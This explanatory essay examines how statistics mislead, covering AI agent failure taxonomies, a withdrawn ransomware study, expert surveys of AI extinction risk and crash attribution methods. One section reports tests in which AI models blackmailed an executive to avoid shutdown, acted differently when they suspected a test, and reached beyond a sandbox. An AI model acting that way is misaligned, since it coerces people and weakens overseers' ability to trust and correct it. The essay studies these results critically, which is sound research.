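Cemri and colleagues' percentages are almost certainly shares of all the failure labels given to the 1,642 runs, not shares of the runs. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, which covers the logs of 1,242 of these runs, o1 marked each of the 14 failures as present or absent, so one run can have several. Shares of runs would therefore add up to 100 percent only by coincidence, and these percentages do add up to 100, apart from rounding. Cemri and colleagues describe them as the "prevalence" of each failure in the runs, which suggests that agents repeated steps in 15.7 percent of runs. If the average run had two labels, agents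 would have repeated steps in about 31 percent.

The shares also depend on which systems the researchers tested. AppWorld often stopped too early and OpenManus tended to repeat steps, but each contributed only 30 runs, while a system for solving math problems contributed 597. A more even mix would have produced different percentages even if every system had behaved the same way. Most of the runs also used older models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or weaker ones.

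Cemri and colleagues looked for failures that better system design could reduce. Others have since treated the prominence of design problems as a finding. SoftwareSeni's *Why Forty Percent of Multi-Agent AI Projects Fail* tells businesses that nearly 79 percent of problems come from specification and coordination, "not technical implementation". That figure is the sum of the first two categories in the earlier version. None of the 14 kinds of failure covers a broken server or software tool, so sorting failures with this list could hardly have shown that technical implementation was to blame.

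*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists failure rates "across our trajectories" that are almost identical to those Cemri and colleagues reported for different agents, including 9.1 percent for wrongly checking the result. Yet its own comparison finds this failure in 14 to 50 percent of successful runs and 66 to 94 percent of failed ones, depending on the model. The overall rate for those runs must therefore be at least 14 percent, so it can't be 9.1 percent, and the list was probably copied.

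That comparison is more informative than the list because it includes successful runs. With one model, the fault appeared in nearly all the failed runs, but also in half of the successful ones. It is still a warning sign, but removing it might prevent far fewer than 94 percent of failures. Testing a remedy comes closer to telling developers what they need to know than any share of labels does. Cemri and colleagues added a check of the overall goal to ChatDev and report a 15.6 percent improvement in task success.

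Agreement between coders in these studies looks high, partly because the researchers measured it after practice. Three experts in the Cemri study reached an average kappa of 0.88, but they coded only 15 runs and revised the definitions after each batch of five. On two new systems, without further revisions, kappa was 0.79. The model o1 agreed with the experts on 94 percent of labels when given worked examples (kappa 0.77) and on 89 percent without them (kappa 0.58). The raw percentages are high because most types of failure are absent from most runs. Even with examples, o1 missed 23 percent of the failures the experts marked.

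Coders for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) began with agreement (kappa) of 0.3 to 0.4, and a later blind check by a second person gave 0.61 to 0.79. The experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) needed five rounds of revision to reach 0.85. People who have spent weeks debating the definitions can be expected to agree more than newcomers who have only the finished list.

### Which agent made the mistake?

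A developer also wants to know which agent to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to find the decisive error in each of 184 failures from 127 systems. An error was decisive if the run would have succeeded without it (the but-for test). When a run had several such errors, the experts chose the earliest.

NHTSA's crash researchers tended to choose the last failure instead. Suppose one agent misreads a question, a second fails to notice that the answer is wrong, and correcting either mistake would have made the task succeed. The rule Zhang and colleagues used puts all the blame on the first agent, while a rule that favored the last failure would put it on the second. The choice of rule alone could therefore reverse a ranking of which agents fail most.

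The experts used the logs to judge what a correction would have changed. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their answers.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Given the whole log at once, it identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with about 21 percent for random guessing. It was better at finding the exact step when given the log one step at a time, but it was still right in only 14.2 percent of cases, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Totals were more reliable than individual attributions. In one system with several agents, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often.

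Newer models often agree about which step caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the root cause in 1,496 failed runs. All three models agreed in 51 percent of cases and two of the three agreed in another 23 percent. People decided the rest. Agreement doesn't prove that the models were right, since they may have learned the same biases, but three random guesses would seldom match in a long log.

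People don't always agree when they label failures. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators all chose the same point in the log in 74 percent of cases, and their multi-rater kappa for the main type of failure was 0.62. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports unanimous labels, but its three annotators reached them by discussing the doubtful cases, so the labels don't show how often they would have agreed without discussion.

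### The 80 percent of ransomware attacks

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's files or steal data and demand payment. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues attributed 80.83 percent of 2,811 recorded attacks to "AI-enabled" groups in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025). Two of the authors worked at MIT's Sloan business school and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

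The paper classified eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted all 2,272 of their attacks in 2024 as AI attacks, with no evidence that AI played a part in each one. Its percentage therefore measures the share of attacks by groups labeled as AI users, rather than the share of attacks that used AI.

The denominator is just as odd. A later table in the paper lists attacks by ten groups, and its 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811, which matches the denominator. The "recorded ransomware events" therefore seem to leave out every other group. The 80.83 percent is the share of those attacks by eight of the ten groups, excluding Play and Medusa. The table's heading describes all ten as "AI associated", and counting them all would have made the figure 100 percent.

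The evidence for the labels was weak too. The sources cited for four groups, which carried out 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, are advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, points out that none of these advisories mention AI. The source for Akira, which carried out 314 attacks in 2024, is a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

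The paper's body attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but its summary makes the stronger claim that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". An MIT Sloan blog post then said that 80 percent of attacks "now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025) put the number in his headline, *Artificial intelligence used in 80% of ransomware attacks*, and linked to the paper.

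Security researchers criticized the paper that October. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that people who respond to ransomware attacks still find that criminals get in through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the paper's methods. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, gave the blog post a more neutral title.

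Beaumont's evidence covers how attackers get in, so it can't show whether they also use AI to write their emails or choose their victims. The critics showed that the 80 percent figure had no basis, but they did not establish the true share. Beaumont also wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", which soon needed revising because Incident 1578 in the AI Incident Database, dated July 2026, is a reported attack by a ransomware operator driven by a large language model.

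## What do headline percentages about AI catastrophe and AI misbehavior measure?

"A 10 percent chance of human extinction" is one person's opinion or a summary of many people's opinions. "A 96 percent blackmail rate" is the share of test runs in which an AI model attempted blackmail, in a situation researchers had designed to encourage blackmail. Neither figure is an attribution statistic, because neither gives the share of events that had a particular cause. But people often quote both without their conditions, as officials did with the 94 percent crash figure. An opinion quoted that way is a headline probability, a single percentage for how likely an outcome is, given without the question people were answering.

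### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". Harris warned that half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI", as quoted in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers*. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* calls this claim false and counts three uses of it in the talk, which also mentioned "over 700 top academics and researchers".

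The source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied. It told them the survey would take about 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses".

Harris's wording follows a question about human inability to control future AI systems. Only 162 people answered it, and their median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of them gave 10 percent or more. "Half" is therefore accurate for those 162 people, but 700 is the number of people who answered any part of the survey. Harris also mentioned only extinction, while the question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could include a future in which billions of people are alive but have lost all say in what happens.

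Some critics have also misread the small number of answers as a sign that most people skipped the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organization assigned different questions to people at random. Answers from a random sample of 162 are enough to estimate the views of all the respondents to within about 8 percentage points. A similar question asked about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Of the 559 people who answered it, 48 percent gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

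Generalizing from the respondents to all AI researchers is harder, because five in six of those invited did not reply. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, although the invitations did not mention risk. In the next survey, in 2023, respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5 percent. This evidence makes it unlikely that researchers already worried about AI produced the median, but it can't show what those who didn't reply would have said.

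The claim also leaves out how much the respondents disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. The median was 5 percent, so a speaker who wanted to reassure people could have used the same answers to say that half of AI researchers put the chance at 5 percent or less. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to 14 percent. On average, the same people gave "extremely good" outcomes a 24 percent chance.

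### What happens when the wording changes

In 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey with authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. This time it wrote to around 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. The table gives the answers to four versions of the question:

| What people gave a probability for | Answers in 2022 | Median | Mean | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
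| An "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run effect, assuming that machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causing the same | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | Not asked | | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

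Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet people who read the more specific question gave higher answers. Different people answered each version, and in 2022 AI Impacts thought the gap might be due to chance. The gap appeared again in 2023 with much larger groups, and a 3.2-point difference between the averages of groups that large would rarely arise by chance. AI Impacts' other explanation now looks better, which is that people tend to find an outcome more believable when the question describes how it could happen.

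The 2023 answers can support several headlines. On the "extremely bad" question, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, compared with between 41 and 51 percent on the other questions. The 38 percent figure was down from 48 percent a year earlier, but the 2023 survey also included authors from four more venues, so researchers may not have become less worried.

Journalists mostly reported the median. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Such headlines present the middle answer of a group that disagreed widely as a belief the group shares. They also omit disempowerment, which the estimate also covers, and AI Impacts admits that it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal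 extinction.

The conditions would fit in a sentence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a policy paper that argues for halting the race to build such systems, cites the 38 percent figure and adds that it is conditional on AI being able to outperform humans on all tasks. The paper includes this condition even though a more alarming number would have helped its case.

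The choice of whom to ask can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a Harvard University talk. Before the talk, their average answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers. People who attend a talk about a danger are probably more worried about it than most, and AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023.

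### The figures of 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys define the disaster more precisely, but not in the same way. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. If organizations and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of "catastrophic" harm within five years. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put different questions to its own panel, which it describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

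| Forecast | What counts as the disaster | Condition | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, mean | More than 1 million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or comparable harm to society, from dangerous AI capabilities | No new precautions | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Institute's experts, median | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event | None | 2050 | 62% |
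| Institute's experts, median | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | Rapid AI progress | 2030 | 1% |
| Institute's experts, median | The same | Rapid AI progress | 2100 | 10% |
| Institute's experts, median | The same | Slow AI progress | 2100 | 2% |

Someone could call any of these figures the chance of an AI catastrophe. The 21.5 percent and 1 percent figures have the same deadline, but the first requires a loss of at least $100 billion and the second requires about 800 million deaths. NHTSA estimates that road crashes in the United States cost more than $200 billion in economic activity in 2010. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures for the 18 risks also can't be added together, because the risks overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both weapons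 and dangerous capabilities.

The institute's panel also produced something close to an attribution statistic for future events. For each expert, the institute divided the probability of an AI catastrophe this century by the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was about two-thirds if AI progresses rapidly and about 30 percent if it progresses slowly. Some forecasters with high shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. That is a reason to expect AI to be involved in a large share of catastrophes, but it doesn't follow that removing AI would remove two-thirds of the danger, because some of those catastrophes, such as a war in which AI chose some of the targets, might have happened anyway.

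The estimates that reached the most people in 2026 came from individuals. In September Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists two higher estimates from other researchers. Geoffrey Irving said about 50 percent, with no time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three may have been answering different questions, since their time limits and conditions differ, but a list of only the percentages would suggest that they disagree about the same one.

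Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept Hubinger's ten-year limit in its headline and attributed the estimate to a researcher at Anthropic. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, called the estimate "Anthropic's warning", which makes one employee's personal estimate sound like the company's finding. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, without giving a number. His wording leaves no percentage to misquote, but one reader may take "meaningful" to mean 1 percent and another 40 percent.

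Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This figure measures a policy preference, which even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could share.

### Experts against trained forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war or disease. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 percent chance and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. AI experts gave it a 3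 percent chance of causing extinction, and superforecasters 0.38 percent. Individual answers ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, even after excluding the highest and lowest 5 percent and the few people who answered zero.

The participants argued for four months and could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller exercise with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The gap was even wider at the start of this exercise, when the worried participants gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20 percent chance and the skeptics gave it 0.12 percent.

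Part of the gap may come from who took part. The tournament's experts were not a random sample of people who know about AI. About 42 percent of them, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. AI achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. People who had predicted the near future well also did not give consistently higher or lower chances of extinction than people who had predicted it badly,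 so the experts' better forecasts about AI do not show that they are right about extinction.

The public's estimates depended heavily on how the question was asked, which is a problem for anyone who quotes such numbers. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

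The examples may have lowered the answers, but a percentage scale also influences them, because most people think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament's future, notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. Format also affects readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20".

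AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its survey. A researcher who means 0.0001 percent and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who have not. These are fair points, and people used to working with probabilities are probably less easily swayed. But even an effect 10,000 times weaker than the public's would be a factor of 60, which would reduce 5 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

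### Is a bad number better than none?

Some critics conclude that these percentages carry no information, because even AI experts have no valid technical basis for such predictions. We trust a weather forecaster's "10 percent" because it rains on about a tenth of the days that get that forecast. Nobody can have a record like that for human extinction. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, largely accepts this point. When the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and others attacked forecasting tournaments as a way to judge extreme events, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answered that this had never been the goal and that the program needed questions that resolve quickly. *Improving judgments of existential risk* likewise acknowledges that debates about the long term tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh competing claims.

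AI Impacts replies that policy depends on judgments about the future whether or not anyone states them as probabilities. A government that lets a company train a more powerful model has in effect judged the danger to be small enough, but if it refuses to give a number, others have no estimate to dispute.

The reply is right about decisions, but it doesn't make the numbers more accurate. The evidence for their accuracy is thin. Tournament participants did much better than the public on short-range questions, and the median of their forecasts did better than most individuals. The institute's 2026 panel also sensibly gave higher risks for rapid AI progress than for slow. But a change of format shifted answers 600,000-fold, the more specific question got higher answers, and two groups of serious people remained far apart after months of argument. AI Impacts' median for extremely bad outcomes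 was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, perhaps because opinions were stable or perhaps because 5 is a convenient small number.

These surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe. Even rough guesses are enough to refute the claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. But the surveys can't establish whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 10 percent. That difference hardly matters for precautions with small downsides, which may be worth taking even at 1 percent. It matters a great deal for those with large downsides, such as stopping AI development for decades.

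### The 96 percent blackmail rate

Misbehavior in tests is easier to count. For *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the model is told to promote American industry, but the company is changing direction. The model reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

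The researchers kept the affair, the deadline and the lack of a harmless way out, and varied the rest. When the company neither changed direction nor planned to replace the model, almost all the models consistently refrained from blackmail. Either the change of direction or the planned replacement could be enough to produce it, as with the sleeping driver and the failed brakes. Instructions not to endanger people or use their private affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate, in one comparison from 96 to 37 percent, but did not eliminate blackmail.

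Lynch and colleagues wrote that they had seen no evidence of such behavior in real use. They deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, whereas real situations usually offer other options. They also put the important facts close together, which may have prompted the models to use the affair simply because it was there.

The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model, so the margin of error on the 96 percent blackmail rate runs from about 90 to 99 percent. Because every run used the same scenario, the results provide little evidence of how often a model would face a similar situation at work. Estimating the rate of blackmail in real use would also require knowing how often a model has a secret to use, a reason to use it and no better option.

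News outlets treated these conditions differently in their headlines. Fortune gave the rate as up to 96 percent when the models' goals or existence are threatened. VentureBeat gave a 96 percent blackmail rate "against executives", and TechCrunch reported that most AI models "will resort to blackmail". TechCrunch's wording turns results from a scenario designed to trap the models into a general prediction about their behavior. Still, the experiment did show that models from several companies could choose blackmail without being told to.

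### When the model suspects a test

In another version of the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. (These are the model's statements, and Anthropic later found in its investigation of the 2026 security incidents that it had relied too much on such statements.)

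A lower rate of misbehavior in tests can therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it is better at spotting tests. Suppose a model blackmails as often as Claude Opus 4 did, both when it believes a scenario is real and when it believes it is a test. If it judges a quarter of its runs to be tests, its overall blackmail rate is 43 percent. If it judges 96 percent to be tests, the rate is 8 percent, although it is still just as likely to blackmail when it believes the scenario is real.

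Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the closed environment that is supposed to contain a model. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in a British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

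A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and some of the improvement from 39 to 3.1 percent is probably real. Suspicion also doesn't always make a model more careful. In Anthropic's rerun of its security incident, the models wrote that they were in a simulation before every harmful action. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake, so nobody can correct the published rate by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

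### Where the comparison with crashes stops

The researchers who produced the crash figure, the survey figure and the test rate all wrote down the limits. NHTSA's statisticians said that a "critical reason" was not the cause of a crash, AI Impacts published its exact questions, and Lynch and colleagues explained how they had closed off the harmless options. These limits each took a sentence or more to state, and the numbers were much easier to repeat without them.

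But researchers could check the claim about drivers by reopening the crash files, counting all the factors instead of one, and eventually comparing crashes per mile with and without a human at the wheel. They can check claims about AI misbehavior in a similar way, by rerunning a scenario with one thing changed or by searching records of real use.

Forecasters can't check their probabilities of extinction against past outcomes. Extinction has never happened, which is consistent with almost any small probability, and a forecaster who always put the chance at zero would have a perfect record until it did. If the true chance were 1 percent a year, humanity would still have about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten years, so surviving a decade would barely distinguish that risk from one of 1 in a million.

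Smaller disasters will provide some evidence. The institute's experts thought it more likely than not that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and it should be possible to check that forecast by then. But someone will first have to decide whether the event was AI-driven. If an agent with too many permissions shuts down a power grid, the company that runs it may well call the shutdown user error.

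## How can these statistics be made more honest?

Most of the faults in these figures have known remedies. Epidemiologists can calculate what removing a factor would prevent, traffic researchers film ordinary driving as well as crashes, and forecasters can score predictions against what happened. These methods take time or money, and none of them turns a list of recorded causes into a forecast of what a new machine would do. The easiest remedy is to state what was counted, and how, wherever the number is published.

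### Calculating what a remedy would prevent

Epidemiologists use the term "population attributable fraction" for the share of cases that would be prevented by removing a factor completely. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, define it as (O − E) / O, where O is the number of cases observed and E is the number expected if nobody had been exposed to the factor. In their example, an estimate from the early 1950s for England and Wales, 11,189 lung cancer deaths were observed and 1,875 were expected without smoking, so 83 percent of the deaths were attributable to smoking.

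Nobody can observe E, so researchers have to infer it by comparing people with and without the factor. According to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, Levin proposed the first formula for this in 1953:

attributable fraction = p × (RR − 1) / [1 + p × (RR − 1)]

Here p is the share of the population, or of trips, with the factor. RR is the relative risk, which is the rate of harm with the factor divided by the rate without it.

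In the wet-road example, drivers speed on 30 percent of trips. They have 16 crashes in 30,000 speeding trips and 8 in the other 70,000, so the relative risk is 4.67. The formula gives 0.3 × 3.67 / (1 + 0.3 × 3.67), or 52 percent. The right answer is 50 percent, because 12 of the 24 crashes would remain if everyone slowed down. The formula's result is slightly too high because speeding drivers have bald tires more often than other drivers, so it counts some of the tires' harm as harm from speed.

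To correct this, we can compare speeding drivers with careful drivers on the same kind of tires. The 30,000 speeding trips would then have produced 4 crashes instead of 16, a relative risk of 4. Mansournia and Altman give a second formula that works with a corrected figure like this one:

attributable fraction = share of cases with the factor × (1 − 1 / RR)

For speeding, that is 67 percent × ¾, or 50 percent. This version also relates an involvement share to a preventable fraction. If a factor doubles the risk, removing it prevents only half the cases in which it was present.

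The error from Levin's formula can be much larger than two points. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20 percent of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, another 30 percent have one that triples it, and nobody has both. The formula attributes 16.7 percent of cases to the first exposure and 37.5 percent to the second, a total of 54.2 percent, although removing both would prevent only about 44 percent. The total is too high because the formula assumes that everyone without a given exposure has the lowest risk, when many of them have the other exposure. Counting the cases directly gives 11.1 and 33.3 percent, which add up to 44.4. The example therefore doesn't prove, as the paper claims, that such fractions don't add up even when exposures never overlap.

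Even a correct calculation assumes that removing one factor leaves the others unchanged. Drivers who get new tires may feel safer and speed more. Mansournia and Altman also warn that the fraction assumes a perfect remedy, and they recommend a "generalised impact fraction" for partial ones. Suppose a campaign persuades drivers to slow down on 10,000 of the 30,000 speeding trips. If those drivers all have bald tires, the campaign prevents 8 of the 24 crashes, or 33 percent. If they all have good tires, it prevents 2, or 8 percent, and the people who respond to safety campaigns may well be the ones who look after their tires.

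### Dividing the credit

For drivers who speed on bald tires, slowing down would prevent 80 percent of crashes and new tires would prevent 70 percent. These preventable fractions add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be shares of one total. Sometimes people do need shares that add up to the whole, as when a speeding driver and the garage that passed his tires have to split the bill for the crashes.

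The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to do this in 1953, for dividing the winnings of people who cooperate in a game. Applied to crashes, his method removes the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each removal prevents. Of the 10 crashes, 2 remain if the drivers slow down, 3 if they get new tires and 1 if they do both:

| Order of remedies | Prevented by slowing down | Prevented by new tires | Crashes left |
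|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down, then new tires | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| New tires, then slow down | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Speeding therefore gets 5 crashes, bald tires get 4, and the ordinary risk of a wet road gets 1. Six of the crashes needed both faults, and each fault gets half of those. The division is fair in the sense that neither fault's share depends on which is counted first. A fault that made no difference would get nothing.

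Epidemiologists use the same idea. As *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* explains, Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging the effect of removing each exposure over every order in which the exposures could be removed. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, instead divide the total according to one sequence. That makes sense if one factor leads to another, as when a late start leads to speeding, but speed and tires have no such obvious order.

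But slowing down in the example prevents 8 crashes if the tires stay bald and 2 if somebody has already replaced them, and no remedy prevents 5. A transport minister who took the 5 as a forecast would expect slower driving to halve these crashes, when it would cut them by four-fifths if the tires stayed bald. If a law on tires is already certain to pass, the minister needs to use the 2 as the forecast.

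The shares also depend on which factors the analyst lists. Suppose none of the ten crashes would have happened on a dry road, and the analyst adds rain as a third factor. Averaging over all six orders gives rain 4.5 crashes, speeding 3 and tires 2.5. Speeding's share drops from 50 to 30 percent, although the crashes are the same. A company that wanted its product to look like a smaller cause could list more of the other factors.

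The method also needs a crash rate for every combination of factors. Two factors have 4 combinations, but ten have 1,024, and few crash databases are large enough to provide a rate for each one.

### Filming the trips that ended safely

All of these calculations require knowing how common a factor is when nothing goes wrong. Tom Dingus and colleagues at Virginia Tech measured this for a 2016 study. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), more than 3,500 volunteers drove as usual for one to two years in their own cars, fitted with cameras and sensors, and covered over 35 million miles. The researchers compared 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage with samples of ordinary driving.

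Fatigue, error, impairment or distraction was present in nearly 90 percent of the crashes, which on its own resembles the 94 percent figure. But the cameras also showed that drivers do something distracting more than 50 percent of the time, so a "driver-related factor" is present during at least half of ordinary driving.

For distraction alone, the comparison allows a rough estimate of how many crashes could be prevented. Likelier's *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, a page that quotes the study, reports that distraction was present in 68.3 percent of crashes and raised the risk by a factor of 2. With these figures, Mansournia and Altman's second formula gives about 34 percent as the share of crashes attributable to distraction. GEICO's *Distracted Driving* reports the study's own estimate that eliminating distraction could prevent 4 million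 of the 11 million US crashes a year, or 36 percent. The same findings could support a headline that distraction plays a part in two-thirds of crashes or one that ending it would prevent about one-third.

Control periods still leave a choice of which ordinary driving to use. Dingus and colleagues compared everything with "model driving", in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. In Dingus, *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*, a set of slides, he notes that this strict comparison makes the risks look higher. *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving* shows how much it matters for drivers talking on a handheld phone. The last column follows from the counts in that paper:

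| Comparison | Crashes (talking / comparison group) | Ordinary driving (talking / comparison group) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talking, against drivers with no distraction (the 2016 study) | 34 / 235 | 626 / 9,420 | 2.2 |
| Everyone talking, against everyone not talking | 34 / 776 | 626 / 18,991 | 1.3 |
| Drivers only talking, against drivers with no distraction | 16 / 235 | 534 / 9,420 | 1.2 |

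The odds ratio in the top row is 34/235 divided by 626/9,420, and here it roughly equals the relative risk. In 18 of the 34 crashes, the driver was also doing something else, such as dialing or reaching for an object. The 2016 comparison attributed the harm from those activities to talking, but excluded distracted drivers from the other group. With so few crashes, neither 1.3 nor 1.2 is clearly different from 1, the value for no added risk.

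"Model driving" also included driving errors. In 141 of the 235 undistracted crashes, the driver had made an error, most often going too fast to be safe while within the speed limit.

Estimates for handheld phone use in general also vary. NHTSA reports two odds ratios from the same set of films. The 2016 study found a ratio of 3.6, with drivers using a phone 6.4 percent of the time. Using Levin's formula, that attributes 14 percent of crashes to phone use. A later study compared each crash with ordinary driving by the same person at a similar speed, at a similar time of day and in similar weather. It found a ratio of 1.8, which gives 5 percent. Guo and Lu (2022), in *How many crashes does cellphone use contribute to?*, put the figure at 8 percent, with a range of 6 to 19. They specify that "sober, alert, and attentive driving behavior" would replace the phone use, whereas most attribution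 statistics don't specify an alternative.

Comparing each driver with themselves helps because people who phone at the wheel may take other risks too. The opposite bias also occurs. The 2016 study found that drivers dealing with a child in the back seat had a lower risk than model drivers. The distraction itself is unlikely to improve driving, so the likelier explanation is that parents drive more carefully with children aboard.

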